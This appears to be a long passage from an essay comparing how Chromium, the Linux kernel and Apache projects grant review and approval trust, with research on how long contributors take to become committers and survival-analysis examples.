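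An overloaded owner can share the work with committers who have no approval rights over the directory. A committer who knows the details often reviews a change closely before an owner considers its overall design. The owner can then rely on the committer as a trusted reviewer of the details instead of repeating the close reading, but the change still needs an owner's approval.

Wide changes have the opposite problem of needing too many owners. If a change needs approval from five people, and each independently has an 80% chance of replying the same day, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Chromium (2023) advises authors who need three or more owners to have one main reviewer read the entire change first, so that the owners don't all spend time on problems anybody could find.

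The project can waive the separate approvals for mechanical changes, such as renaming a function wherever it occurs. The owners of some widely used code can approve the edits that follow from their own changes, and a developer planning dozens of similar changes can apply for one waiver to cover them all. Another committer still has to review each change, and whoever uses the waiver is responsible for confirming that somebody has appropriately reviewed every line.

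This works for renaming a function because one reviewer can understand every edit. It wouldn't suit a change to how the browser stores passwords, which might raise different questions in each directory. The author would need approval from many owners because no one person would know enough to review the whole change.

### What Google's payroll supplies

Google made more than 100,000 commits to Chromium in 2024, about 94% of the total, according to *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* on Google's blog (Sreekanta, 2025). Its share of owners or reviews could be higher or lower. Because Google makes most of the commits, Chromium is weak evidence of what a ladder like this could achieve with volunteers.

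Being paid to work on Chromium helps at each step. A new Google engineer already has colleagues who can vouch for her, whereas a volunteer has to get to know three committers. She has time at work to make the substantial changes that ownership requires, and she may sit near an owner who can discuss her shadow reviews. Engineers at Intel and other contributing companies can have some of the same advantages, so the difference is partly between paid and unpaid contributors. But in ChromiumOS, a related operating system with its own rules, only Google employees can give the required approval.

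Reviewers' duties also suit a paid job. Chromium asks reviewers to aim to respond three times per working day. Owners have to investigate and fix security problems in their code within set deadlines, and they can't opt out while they remain owners. A volunteer with two free hours on a Sunday could review a change well and still not meet these expectations.

Google employees on the Chrome team take turns at "gardening", the job of keeping Chromium's shared code building and passing its tests. Outsiders don't do it, mainly because the project doesn't want to require it of unpaid people, but also because some of the tools aren't public. New team members can wait six to eight weeks before joining the rota.

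A volunteer project could still adopt much of the design. OWNERS files take little work to maintain, and a shadow review can take place by email over two weeks. The project would probably have to accept slower replies and name more owners for each directory. Finding those owners could be hard, since each would need to know the code and stay active.

In *AI coding policy*, Byers (2025) told Chromium's developers of anecdotal evidence that owners were starting to find reviewing harder, because they were receiving more changes and some were of lower quality. He encouraged reviewers, before spending time on a change, to ask its author whether they had thoroughly reviewed it themselves.

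## The Linux kernel: personal statements of review and named maintainers

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, relies mostly on email and personal trust, whereas Chromium's review software blocks a change until the right people have approved it. Contributors send patches to a mailing list, other developers reply, and a maintainer who is satisfied applies the patch to her own copy of the code. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, Linus Torvalds has the final say on what goes into the main version, but very few patches reach him directly. He depends on maintainers, who depend on reviewers, many of whom hold no position in the project.

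### The lines below a patch

Suppose the contributor from the mapping library, whom we can call Dana, fixes a kernel driver that crashes when a satellite-navigation receiver sends an empty message. (A driver is code that lets the kernel operate a piece of hardware.) Her patch also alters one line of the code for serial ports. By the time it reaches the main version, its description might read like this:

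```
gnss: ignore empty messages from the receiver

The driver crashes if the receiver sends an empty message.
Check the length before reading the first byte.

Tested-by: Ivo Marsh <ivo@example.com>
Reviewed-by: Mei Lin <mei@example.com>
Acked-by: Omar Reid <omar@example.com> # serial port part
Signed-off-by: Dana Cole <dana@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Lena Fox <lena@example.com>
```

Kernel developers call the last five lines tags. Dana adds her Signed-off-by to certify that she wrote the patch or has the right to submit it under an open-source licence. Lena, who maintains the part of the kernel that includes the driver, signs off because she passed the patch on. A sign-off is a record of where the patch came from and who passed it on, and is not a judgement of its quality.

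Ivo's Tested-by means that he ran the patch successfully in some environment, perhaps on his own receiver. He may not have read the code.

Omar maintains the serial-port code. He didn't write or forward the patch, so he records his approval with an Acked-by, and his note after the # sign limits that approval to the line that concerns him. An Acked-by requires a less thorough reading than a Reviewed-by.

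Developers have long disagreed about who should use Acked-by. *Reforming Acked-by* (Linville, 2014) quotes Paul Walmsley's complaint that the tag had two incompatible uses: a maintainer's clearance for someone else to merge a patch, and a casual review by a person with no responsibility for the code. One participant in the discussion dismissed a stranger's ack as a useless "+1" that wasn't worth recording. Ojeda's edits to the kernel's documentation (*docs*, 2025) settled on a fairly broad definition. An Acked-by still usually comes from a maintainer, but the code's original author or an important user may also give one, ideally with a note explaining their interest. Ojeda adds that such a user may like the feature without having done a technical review.

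### What a reviewer states

Mei's Reviewed-by has a more exact meaning. By offering it, she agrees to the four clauses of the reviewer's statement of oversight:

- **(a)** She has carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the main kernel.
- **(b)** She has sent any problems, concerns or questions to the author, and the author's response satisfies her.
- **(c)** She believes that the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it, even if somebody could still improve it.
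- **(d)** She believes the patch is sound, but doesn't guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or work properly in every situation, unless she says otherwise elsewhere.

Under clause (b), the tag records a conversation about the patch as well as a reading of it. If Mei asks why the driver doesn't log empty messages and Dana never answers, Mei shouldn't offer the tag, even if she finds no bug.

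Under clause (c), Mei also judges whether the kernel should have the change. Vlastimil Babka, quoted by Brown (2026) in *docs*, likewise said that a reviewer has to agree with the larger design and the reason for the change, as well as find no bugs. The word "known" makes the clause easier to satisfy, since a reviewer who looks less closely will know of fewer issues.

Dana adds Mei's tag herself when she sends the next version of the patch. If she has changed the patch substantially since Mei read it, she should remove the tag and usually say so in her notes. Kozlowski (2025) extended this advice to Acked-by tags and asked authors to explain the removal. In Chromium, Gerrit keeps or removes approvals when an author uploads a new version. Kernel reviewers depend more on the author's honesty and on someone noticing if she keeps a tag she should have removed.

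### Anyone may give it

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, proposed the statement in October 2007. Developers at that year's kernel summit had discussed using Reviewed-by to document how much oversight a patch had received. A few had started adding the tag, but there was no agreed meaning, so it had been of little use. Corbet's proposal, *RFC* (2007), was a request for comments sent to the kernel's main mailing list. He modelled its text on the certificate behind Signed-off-by. The draft was close to the present statement but had a fifth clause, since dropped, in which the reviewer accepted that her tag would remain on the public record indefinitely.

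Jan Engelhardt suggested reserving the Reviewed-by tag for maintainers and other "important" people who had looked at the patch in depth. Dreier (2007), in *RFC*, disagreed and thought anyone should be able to supply one. The tag's weight in the decision to merge might depend on who gave it, but he didn't want the project to formalise that.

The official text similarly states that any interested reviewer who has done the work can offer the tag, and that tags from people known to understand the subject and review thoroughly will normally improve a patch's chances of acceptance. The only restriction on who can be a reviewer came in May 2026. After an AI review tool had issued a tag, Corbet (2026), in *docs*, accepted wording that limits the tag to "a person with known identity".

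### A reputation system without a rank

The kernel therefore has no formal rank for trusted reviewers, and each maintainer decides whose tags to rely on. In a reply to Kozlowski's *Stop false review statements* (2026), Laurent Pinchart wrote that a maintainer will trust some people's tags enough that she needn't look at the patch, ignore other people's completely, and treat the rest as something in between.

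A reviewer earns this trust mainly by being useful. In the thread that began with Sang's *Keeping reviews meaningful* (2019), Jan Kara reported that Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, tended to ignore a bare Reviewed-by tag from anyone who hadn't earned credit by finding bugs in reviews. James Bottomley added that the maintainer alone decides whether to accept a tag.

Suppose Mei reviews 20 patches over a year to drivers that Lena maintains, and finds several bugs that Lena would have missed. Lena starts reading Mei's comments first, and later stops checking the parts that Mei has covered. Mei has become a trusted reviewer solely because of the reviews Lena has seen, without a nomination, a vote or a new permission.

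This arrangement also makes better use of outside experts. The geographer from the mapping example would still need a maintainer to apply a kernel patch, but a maintainer who knew her work could rely on her Reviewed-by tag straight away.

Trusted reviewers save maintainers time. If Lena, a maintainer, has six hours a week for review and needs 45 minutes to review a patch from scratch, she can handle eight patches a week. If she needs only 15 minutes for a patch that Mei, a reviewer she trusts, has already reviewed, she can handle 24. Mei's review still takes time, so the total work may not fall, but some of it moves from one overloaded maintainer to reviewers, who can be more numerous.

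The disadvantage is that only a few people may know a reviewer's reputation. Omar has never worked with Mei, so he has no reason to trust her more than a stranger. If Lena leaves, her successor may have to learn for himself whose reviews are good, although he can start with the tags in old patches. Mei also can't easily tell how much Lena trusts her. Ts'o complained that when he announced he would ignore a bare Acked-by from someone he couldn't assess, people "yelled at" him for not following the documented process.

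Newcomers also give review tags that maintainers can't yet use. Pinchart thought this was worth accepting if the newcomers were really trying to improve, because their reviews would become more valuable over time. He considered it uncontroversial that the kernel needs more skilled reviewers.

### Does Reviewed-by mean that someone ran the code?

In June 2014, Josh Triplett gave a Reviewed-by tag to a small patch to one of the kernel's scripts. Joe Perches, who had written the patch, replied that reviewing was "pretty useless" for such a patch, which needed testing, and that he had tested it for only ten seconds.

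The exchange prompted Chinner (2014), in *MAINTAINERS*, to argue that reviewers had to test patches too. The official statement required them to believe that a patch was free of known issues, and he thought they could say so only after applying, compiling and testing it. He therefore took a Reviewed-by to imply a Tested-by and an Acked-by, and said that anyone who had only read the code in an email program should use Acked-by.

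Andrew Morton, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied with a jokingly precise figure, saying that Chinner had "just described 94.7%" of Reviewed-by tags, meaning that most reviewers hadn't applied and tested the patch. In the same thread, Steven Rostedt (2014) raised the figure to 94.8% and included himself. He used the tag to mean that he had agonised over a patch until he understood it as well as if he had written it, but he didn't always test or even compile it.

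The text fits Rostedt's reading better. Reviewers state that they have done a technical review, but they don't guarantee that the patch works. Testers have their own tag, which would be largely redundant if every reviewer had to test. Bottomley took the same view in 2019, saying that a reviewer who had also tested the patch would add a Tested-by. Many reviewers also couldn't run a driver because they don't own the hardware.

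Chinner nevertheless identified a real weakness. Someone who only skimmed the patch can add the same line as Rostedt, and the maintainer has to know the reviewers to tell the difference.

### Keeping reviews meaningful

In 2019, Wolfram Sang, who maintains the kernel's code for I2C, a common way of connecting chips, tried to make the Reviewed-by tag more informative. His main proposal was that reviewers describe what they had and hadn't checked. He also wanted developers to distinguish Reviewed-by from Acked-by more strictly, use Acked-by for trivial patches, and criticise each other constructively when they didn't.

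Leon Romanovsky objected that the extra work would lead to fewer reviews without improving them. Maintainers didn't fully trust a tag from a one-time contributor, and they wouldn't trust the contributor's description of the review either.

Sang replied that he believed by default that a new reviewer had done the work and wasn't asking her for proof, but he didn't know which parts of the patch she had covered. He had the same problem with people he knew well. If Linus Walleij reviewed a patch, Sang was sure he had thoroughly checked the parts about GPIO, the simple electrical pins on a chip. But Sang couldn't tell whether Walleij had had time to check the locking, which prevents two pieces of code from altering the same data at once. If a patch had three bare tags, all three reviewers might have skipped the same part.

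Sang's reply answers part of Romanovsky's objection. A description helps even a maintainer who trusts the reviewer, because she may not know what the reviewer read. It still takes time to write, although Sang would have accepted "checked everything, all good". Kara thought that describing gaps was a good rule but unenforceable, and he added that people tend to underestimate how much they don't know. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of a particular locking bug won't report that she failed to look for it.

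Sang also admitted that the kernel needed reviewers so badly that maintainers found it hard to be picky about the reviews they got.

Two developers in the thread also gave reasons not to measure the kernel's review capacity by counting tags. Jiri Kosina said that people sometimes overused tags just to get their names into the kernel's history. Geert Uytterhoeven pointed out that many developers, himself included, browse patches on the mailing lists and don't reply if they see nothing wrong, which leaves no record that they looked. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of either effect.

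Tags do help with accountability. According to Kara, a Reviewed-by in the permanent history gives the reviewer credit and provides "another person to blame", whom developers can copy on a bug report. The reviewer isn't obliged to answer. The people named in the MAINTAINERS file have a stronger duty to look after code.

### Reading a MAINTAINERS entry

The MAINTAINERS file lists who maintains each part of the kernel. The entry below comes from an older copy of the Linux kernel documentation's *List of maintainers and how to submit kernel changes*, so the names may have changed. It covers drivers for power-management chips on computers that use ACPI, a standard for describing a computer's hardware to the operating system. The table leaves out the email and web addresses.

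| Line in the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ACPI PMIC DRIVERS` | The name of this part of the kernel |
| `M: Rafael J. Wysocki` | Send patches to this maintainer |
| `M: Len Brown` | Send patches to this maintainer too |
| `R: Andy Shevchenko` | Copy this designated reviewer on patches |
| `R: Mika Westerberg` | Copy this designated reviewer too |
| `L: linux-acpi` | Use this mailing list for the discussion |
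| `S: Supported` | Someone is paid to look after the code |
| `Q:` and a web address | Follow submitted patches on this page |
| `B:` and a web address | Report bugs here |
| `T: git` and an address | Find the maintainers' working copy of the code here, in Wysocki's `linux-pm` tree |
| `F: drivers/acpi/pmic/` | The entry covers every file in this directory and below it |

The status line shows how much attention a contributor can expect. "Maintained" means someone looks after the code, "Odd Fixes" means its maintainer has little time for it, and "Orphan" means it has no maintainer. In the same copy of the file, another ACPI driver was listed as an orphan, with a mailing list but no named person. A contributor who can't find anyone responsible can write to Morton, the maintainer of last resort.

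Contributors use the MAINTAINERS file to decide whom to email. A script called `get_maintainer.pl` reads a patch and prints the relevant names and mailing lists. Unlike Chromium's OWNERS files, MAINTAINERS doesn't control whether a change may merge.

### Why designated reviewers have their own line

Kernel developers added the R: line to the *MAINTAINERS* file in 2014, after an email discussion about the difficulty of recruiting and retaining reviewers. Walmsley had suggested listing the key reviewers for each part of the kernel because contributors needed to know who they were, and McKenney implemented the idea in a commit. Triplett asked for a matching change to `get_maintainer.pl` so that contributors would automatically copy these reviewers on patches.

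A person with an R: line is sent more patches to read but gains no more authority over them. In 2019, Walmsley proposed that the definition of Acked-by should refer to reviewers with an R: line, but Kara called such a requirement unnecessary bureaucracy that would discourage everyone else. Thomas Gleixner agreed that it was too strict. He said the line was there to make sure that certain people saw the patches, and that anybody else could review them too.

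Developers were slow to use it. More than a year after the change, Jones (2015), in *MAINTAINERS*, counted 1,046 maintainers and only 22 reviewers in the file. He believed that many of the maintainers were really reviewers and proposed changing 11 M: lines to R: lines in areas he helped look after.

His proposal exposed a disagreement about what a maintainer is. Jones described a maintainer as a collector of patches and a reviewer as someone who reviews code. Javier Martinez Canillas thought the difference was how involved a person was with a driver, regardless of who forwarded the patches. Perches (2015) replied that Jones was over-analysing. The file defined "maintained" as someone looking after the code, which didn't have to include sending patches upwards.

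As Perches reads it, an M: line doesn't necessarily give someone the power to merge. The Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* describes a similar arrangement, in which most drivers don't have their own tree and their maintainers review patches on the mailing list of a larger subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own senior maintainers.

### How a name enters the file and leaves it

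To add a maintainer, somebody sends a patch to the MAINTAINERS file, and an existing maintainer applies it like any other patch. The person who wrote a small feature or driver is the natural choice to maintain it, so a contributor can become responsible for a small part of the kernel without first working her way up through other people's code.

A maintainer has to be present and active. The kernel documentation lists three warning signs in a candidate: nobody in the community knows them, they wrote none of the code, and they work for the company that paid for the development rather than the one that did it. It also says that managers almost never make good maintainers, because the job is more like being on call than holding power.

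Any piece of code should have at least two maintainers, so that one can go on holiday and newer people can learn. Maintainers must also be human, because nobody can build trust with a mailing list. One of the lines Jones wanted to change in 2015 listed a chip company's support address as the maintainer.

Maintainers must review every patch that touches only their driver, however trivial, but if a driver has several maintainers, only one needs to respond. They must also make sure that severe bugs are fixed promptly. They are expected to respond within two working days in fast-moving parts of the kernel, such as networking, and within a few weeks in slower parts. A quiet driver may receive only one patch a quarter.

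Designated reviewers join by a more informal route. Gleixner said that maintainers in his area asked people before adding them, and that quite a few declined. Christian Brauner had found that people didn't like to propose themselves because it might seem too assertive about their abilities, and he suggested that maintainers should be readier to add people they trust. A project that waits for people to ask for promotion can therefore miss capable reviewers, even when the next role brings no extra power.

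Subsystem maintainers may remove a colleague who has become inactive. If she played an important part in the code's development, they should move her name to a file called CREDITS. The documentation asks people not to regard removal as a punishment. An inactive maintainer creates extra work, since contributors keep copying her on patches and somebody has to work out how to get an answer. Subsystem maintainers may also delete code that nobody looks after, or refuse new code from companies that repeatedly neglect their duties.

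### From a subsystem tree to the main tree

Dana's patch passes through several people before it reaches Torvalds. She runs `get_maintainer.pl`, which gives her Lena's and Omar's names and two mailing lists. She sends the patch as plain text so that reviewers can quote individual lines in their replies. She can usually expect comments within two to three weeks, and she should wait at least a week before reminding anyone.

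Mei asks for a clearer description, and Ivo tries the patch on his receiver. Dana sends a second version with their tags. Omar adds an Acked-by to let Lena know he is happy for her to take the serial-port line with the rest of the patch, so Dana doesn't have to split it between two trees.

Lena applies the patch to her subsystem tree, her copy of the kernel for the code she looks after, and adds her sign-off. She later sends a pull request, which asks the next person up to merge all the patches she has collected. That person is Torvalds or, in some areas, another maintainer with a larger tree. The sign-offs record who handled the patch along the way.

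Torvalds can hardly repeat the review of every patch in such a batch, so he must trust Lena, just as she trusts Mei. Promoting more reviewers would spare Lena much of the reading, but she would still have to weigh their tags, apply the patches and take responsibility for the result. Some subsystems spread that work among several committers who share one tree.

### Apache, Chromium and the kernel compared

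The three projects look at a person's reviewing at different stages. An Apache committee may first see it after electing her as a committer, and a Chromium owner can test it before sharing approval rights over a directory. A kernel maintainer can watch someone review for years without giving her any rights. The kernel can therefore gain a useful reviewer without a formal step, but each maintainer has to remember who is good at what. In an Apache project, by contrast, everyone can see who is a committer.

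| | Apache | Chromium | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants trust | The PMC elects committers, with at least three votes in favour and no vetoes | Three committers vouch for a new committer; existing owners choose new owners by consensus | Maintainers accept names into the MAINTAINERS file; each maintainer decides whose reviews to rely on |
| Scope | Usually the whole project, but no other Apache project | Committers can review anywhere; owners approve changes to their own directories | Maintainers cover the files in their entry; reviewers are trusted on particular subjects by particular maintainers |
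| Evidence required | Sustained contributions and good conduct, not necessarily reviews | For committers, security credentials and intentions; for owners, at least three months as a committer, substantial work in the directory and high-quality reviews | For maintainers, usually having written the code and being active; for reviewers, no formal test, but a record of finding bugs helps |
| What an approval certifies | A committer accepts the change, either before or after it goes in | An owner accepts the change for that directory; a committer's approval counts towards the two people who must take part | With Reviewed-by, a named person has done a technical review, is satisfied with the author's answers and knows of no reason to keep the patch out |
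| How trust lapses | Normally it doesn't, though projects may retire inactive committers | A script removes owners after several inactive quarters; committers may lose their status after a year | Subsystem maintainers may remove inactive maintainers; other maintainers can simply stop relying on a reviewer's tags |

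## How long it takes to make a trusted reviewer

Chromium requires a committer to wait three months before she can own a directory. Apache and the kernel set no such minimum, so promotion depends on when existing members are convinced. Researchers have used mailing lists and commit logs to measure the time from a person's first recorded activity in a project to their promotion to a given role. Their typical figures range from four months to almost two years. Much of that spread comes from differences in when they start and stop measuring and whom they count.

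### Starting and stopping the clock

The time it takes to become a committer depends on whether it is counted from a contributor's first message or her first change. If she first writes to the mapping library's mailing list in January, sends her first change in June and becomes a committer the following January, she takes 12 months by the first count and seven by the second. Iqbal (2014), in *Understanding Contributor to Developer Turnover Patterns in OSS Projects*, found gaps of this kind in four Apache projects. At Maven, a tool for building Java programs, future committers sent their first email an average of 710 days before their first commit and their first patch 385 days before it, a difference of almost 11 months.

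The end date is also approximate. Most of these studies use the first commit a person puts into the main repository, because the logs record its date, but the committee may have elected them some time earlier.

Iqbal counted only people who had been active for at least four months before their first commit. This rule excludes founders and employees who arrive with commit rights, but it also excludes anyone who earned those rights quickly. The average wait from first email to first commit was 707 days at Ant, 706 at Lucene, 710 at Maven and 452 at Solr, or roughly 15 to 23 months. In *Developer Initiation and Social Interactions in OSS*, Gharehyazie, Posnett and colleagues also studied Ant, Lucene and Solr, plus three other Apache projects. They found median waits of eight months to almost a year, except at Log4j, where the median was four months.

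Both sets of figures can be right. If five people became committers after 2, 5, 8, 12 and 48 months, their median would be eight months. Without the person who took two months, the average would be just over 18 months, mostly because one person took four years. The median is the better guide to how long a typical successful candidate takes, while the average reflects the very long waits some people have.

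### A hundred newcomers

Neither number takes account of the people who never become committers. Suppose researchers collect data on 100 people who joined the mapping library at various times:

| Months since joining | Not yet committers at the start | Became committers | Hazard rate | Other records that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 16 |
| 7–12 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 18 |
| 13–18 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 59 |

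The hazard rate is the share of people still waiting at the start of a period who become committers during it. In the second half-year, 2 of the 80 people still waiting become committers, so the hazard rate is 2.5%.

Sixteen people joined only six months before the researchers collected the data, so their records end after six months. Statisticians call such records censored. Some of the 16 may become committers later, so counting them as failures would make promotion look rarer than it is, while leaving them out would make it look more common.

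Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, counts each person for as long as their record lasts. It multiplies together the chances of *not* becoming a committer in each period. Here, the result is 96% × 97.5% × 98.3%, or 92%, so about 8% of newcomers become committers within 18 months. Dividing seven committers by 100 newcomers would give 7%.

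The seven new committers took 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 months, so their median wait was six months. If another project elected seven people after the same waits, but from 1,000 newcomers, its median would also be six months, even though fewer than 1% of its newcomers succeeded. To gain ten committers at these rates, the mapping library would need about 140 newcomers and the other project about 1,400. We can't work out these numbers from the median wait among successful candidates, and a particular newcomer can't use it to estimate her own wait, since she will probably never become a committer.

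In *Open Borders?*, Bird, Gourley and colleagues (2007) applied survival analysis to the Apache web server, the database Postgres and the programming language Python, measuring the time from a person's first message on the mailing list to her first commit. According to Gharehyazie and colleagues, the study found that the chance of becoming a committer rose with time in the project, peaked and then declined. The pattern makes sense because at first nobody knows the newcomer, and after several years the people still waiting are mostly those who have lost interest or failed to impress the committers. Bird and colleagues also found that a history of submitting patches had a strong effect, and that social standing in the project helped.

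Researchers estimate such effects with a regression model. The version that Tan and colleagues used, called a Cox model, has this form:

**hazard = baseline hazard at that time × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)**

Each X is a fact about the person, such as how many changes she has reviewed so far, and the data determine each β. The number exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the factor by which one more unit of X multiplies the hazard. Suppose the hazard ratio for working at a company is 1.7 and the hazard for a volunteer in months 7 to 12 is 2.5%. A company employee with an otherwise identical record would have a hazard of about 4.3%, so she would still be unlikely to become a committer in those six months.

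### Messages and patches at Apache

Gharehyazie and colleagues mainly studied who becomes a committer, and secondarily when. They reconstructed who had replied to whom on the developer mailing lists of Ant, Axis2/C, Log4j, Lucene, Pluto and Solr, and counted the patches each person had submitted. The lists had 5,816 participants, counting anyone active in two projects twice. Of these, 122 (about 2%) became committers after at least three months of activity.

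The researchers then tried to use each person's first three months of activity to predict who would become a committer. They counted only messages that were replies, either sent or received by that person. Messages were generally as good a predictor as patches, and often better. When comparing a randomly chosen future committer with another random participant, the model based on patches ranked the future committer higher 71% of the time at Ant and 76% at Solr, while the model based on messages did so 87% and 91% of the time. Adding patches to the messages rarely helped much, although Lucene's best model used both.

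The history of one Pluto contributor, whom the paper calls John, shows why conversation might matter. John, a university student, introduced himself on Pluto's mailing list in August 2006 and offered to write code with fellow students. By March 2007 he had submitted 33 patches, and he suggested that he could start committing them himself. A project member encouraged him to stay active on the list and discuss his design decisions there, and said that becoming a committer depended at least as much on community involvement as on code. John became a committer in August 2007, a year after his first message.

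The result may simply reflect committees electing people they have got to know. But a discussion can also show qualities that a reviewer needs and a patch may not reveal, such as taking criticism well. The researchers counted messages without analysing their content, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

One month of messages predicted who would become a committer almost as well as three months did. Future committers seem to behave differently from the start, so part of the wait may just give others time to gather evidence about them. This doesn't mean a committee could safely elect people after a month. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants will become committers, and a model correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 212 people, and only 16 of them would become committers.

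Promotion also seemed to get harder as projects aged. At Lucene, the later half of joiners had about a twelfth the odds of becoming committers that the earlier half had, after controlling for their early messages and patches. The effect was statistically significant in three of the six projects. Some of it may be an artefact of censoring, because the model counted people as committers only if they were promoted before the data ended, and those who joined in the last year had much less time for that than those who joined in the first.

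### Five months at Node.js, ten at Terraform

Tan and colleagues made a similar study of two newer projects: Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and is governed by its community, and Terraform, which sets up cloud computing infrastructure and is developed under the lead of the company HashiCorp. They measured the time from a person's first recorded activity of any kind, including a comment, to that person's first merge, using data up to October 2022.

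At Node.js, 125 of the 2,666 people who began without commit rights (4.7%) gained them, after a median of five months. At Terraform, 98 of 975 (about 10%) did, after a median of ten months. Node.js had the shorter wait but the lower success rate, so a short median wait doesn't mean that commit rights are easy to get.

Both rates are well above the median of under 2% across the 734 popular projects in the same paper. The researchers chose Node.js and Terraform partly because they had unusually many new committers to study, so the two medians describe relatively open projects. The researchers' dates matched Node.js's own published list in 57 of 62 cases. For Terraform, they confirmed 79 of 98 dates, couldn't settle 14, and excluded the five cases with wrong dates from the analysis.

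The figure of under 2% across the 734 projects is harder to interpret. GitHub offers several ways to merge a change, and one of them doesn't reliably record who merged it, so the researchers probably missed some committers. If about half of all contributors are casual, as Pinto and colleagues found, and none of those become committers, the rate among the rest could be twice as high, but that is still under 4% in the median project. The rate was much the same in projects with and without written promotion policies.

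The Cox models for Node.js and Terraform gave these hazard ratios:

| Fact about the contributor | Node.js | Terraform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her submitted changes that the project merged | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| Number of commits she wrote | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Number of changes she reviewed | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Whether she worked for a company | No significant effect | 1.70 |

These ratios are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size, because one unit means something different in each row. It is implausible that one extra review raises anyone's chances by 18%, because a few dozen reviews would then make promotion almost certain.

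People who reviewed more became committers sooner in both projects, even compared with people who had written as many commits. This suggests that some committers consider a candidate's reviewing, which Apache's guidance emphasises less for new committers. The link may also arise because people who already intend to stay review more. The model can't control for that intention because nobody records it.

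The employer effect at Terraform is what one would expect in a company-led project. According to Iqbal, Herraiz and colleagues found something similar in GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, where paid developers began writing code sooner than volunteers did. But an employer's support doesn't speed up promotion everywhere, as it had no effect at Node.js.

At Node.js, people who had posted more offensive comments were more likely to gain commit rights (hazard ratio 1.14). The paper suggests this is because many leading developers are blunt. It may also be because these people commented more overall. The model didn't include the total number of comments each person had posted, and someone who comments often will probably post more offensive comments as well as more helpful ones.

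### Why the hazard falls

In both projects, contributors who had not yet gained trust became less likely to gain it as time passed, gradually at Node.js and sharply during the first ten months at Terraform. Tan and colleagues conclude that newcomers need strong technical skills from the start, and that cultivating them has a limited effect on whether they gain trust.

But the hazard would fall even if each person's chances stayed the same, because the study counted everyone who hadn't become a committer as still waiting in October 2022, including people who had left years earlier. Suppose that 80 of 100 newcomers fix one typo and never return, and the other 20 stay, each with a 5% chance of becoming a committer every month. In the first month, one person in 100 becomes a committer, so the hazard is 1%. After 20 months, about seven of the 20 are still waiting, and each still has a 5% chance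 every month, but the 80 who left are still in the count, so the hazard has dropped to about 0.4%.

The sharp drop at Terraform could also come partly from company employees who received commit rights soon after they arrived. The falling curve doesn't mean that a volunteer who has contributed steadily for 18 months has missed her chance. To estimate her prospects, researchers would have to follow only the people who remained active.

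This may also help explain why Bird and colleagues saw the hazard rise before it fell. They measured time from a person's first message to a mailing list, in projects where people commonly talked for some time before they submitted code. On GitHub, a person's first recorded activity may already be a finished change.

### Becoming a core contributor

*Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) examined 375 projects, far more than the other studies of waiting times, but it measured a different wait, the time until a person became a core contributor. It defined core contributors as the smallest group who together had written 80% of a project's commits. The study recalculated this group every week and left out anyone who joined the group in a project's first 12 weeks, since such people are usually founders.

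Of 92,721 contributors, 8,812 (9.5%) became core contributors. They took between 12 and 312 weeks from their first interaction with the project, with a median of 28 weeks. Using survival analysis, the researchers estimated that 4.98% of contributors to 185 conventional projects became core contributors within 52 weeks of their first commit, compared with 7.25% in 190 projects with a social mission, such as software that helps health workers track disease outbreaks.

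The median of 28 weeks is similar to the times for commit rights, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to earn trust. Suppose the mapping library has 1,000 commits, and three people wrote 500, 200 and 110 of them. Together they wrote 81%, which is over the 80% threshold, so they are the core contributors. Another contributor has written 60. After she writes 60 more, she has 120 and the project has 1,060. It now takes four people to reach 80%, so she becomes a core contributor, though she may never have reviewed a change and somebody else may have merged all of hers.

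Few people in the study had direct commit access before they became core contributors, only 3.2% in conventional projects and 13.4% in the social projects. The measure of core status can also miss good reviewers, such as a geographer who reads every change to the projection code but writes little code herself.

Ouf and colleagues draw practical advice from the way people's activity changed over time. They combined commits, merged changes, comments and other activity into a weekly score, and grouped the 8,812 people by the shape of the resulting curve:

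| Pattern of activity | Share of core contributors | Median time, conventional projects | Median time, social projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low at first, then rising | 20% | 21 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Low and steady | 50% | 27 weeks | 24 weeks |
| High at first, then falling | 30% | 60 weeks | 51 weeks |

The researchers suggest that newcomers take time to understand a project before they make major contributions. This may be good advice, but the table is weak evidence for it, because the point at which someone's wait ends partly determines the shape of their activity curve. Suppose two people each need 100 commits to become core contributors. Asha writes two a week for 15 weeks and then 14 a week for five, so she reaches 100 in week 20. Tom writes 14 a week for five weeks and then one a week for 30, so he reaches 100 in week 35. Tom took longer because he slowed down. If he had kept up his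 early pace, he would have finished in week 8. Slowing down also put him in the group whose activity was "high at first, then falling", which makes it look as if starting fast delayed him.

The comparison also leaves out everyone who started slowly and never became a core contributor. Among all 92,721 people studied, the best early predictor of success was the number of lines a person changed in their first 90 days, which hardly supports starting slowly. The researchers describe their findings as correlational and say they couldn't measure some factors that might matter, such as a project's culture or funding.

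### Learning to review

None of these studies measured how long it takes a person to become good at reviewing. The most direct evidence comes from Czerwonka and colleagues, who found that Microsoft engineers reviewing unfamiliar code caught up with the project's average by their fourth review.

On this evidence, it makes more sense to measure training in reviews than in months. A Chromium committer who does a few shadow reviews a week could complete four within two weeks. A reviewer of a kernel driver that receives one patch a quarter would need a year, and might have forgotten much of the first review by the fourth. A project that wants to train reviewers quickly therefore needs enough suitable changes for them to practise on.

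Bosu, Greiler and Bird's data suggest a slower process, with steep improvement during the first year. This was a year of paid work. At six hours of reviewing a week for 50 weeks, a reviewer gets 300 hours of practice. A volunteer who reviews for two hours a week would need three years to match that. She may not need that much practice, because programming at her day job could teach her some of the same skills. Turzo and Bosu found that general coding experience made reviews more useful, which is some evidence for this.

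New contributors also need time before they can even take part in technical discussions. Iqbal cites a study by von Krogh and colleagues in which newcomers to Freenet, an anonymous communication network, needed between a couple of weeks and several months.

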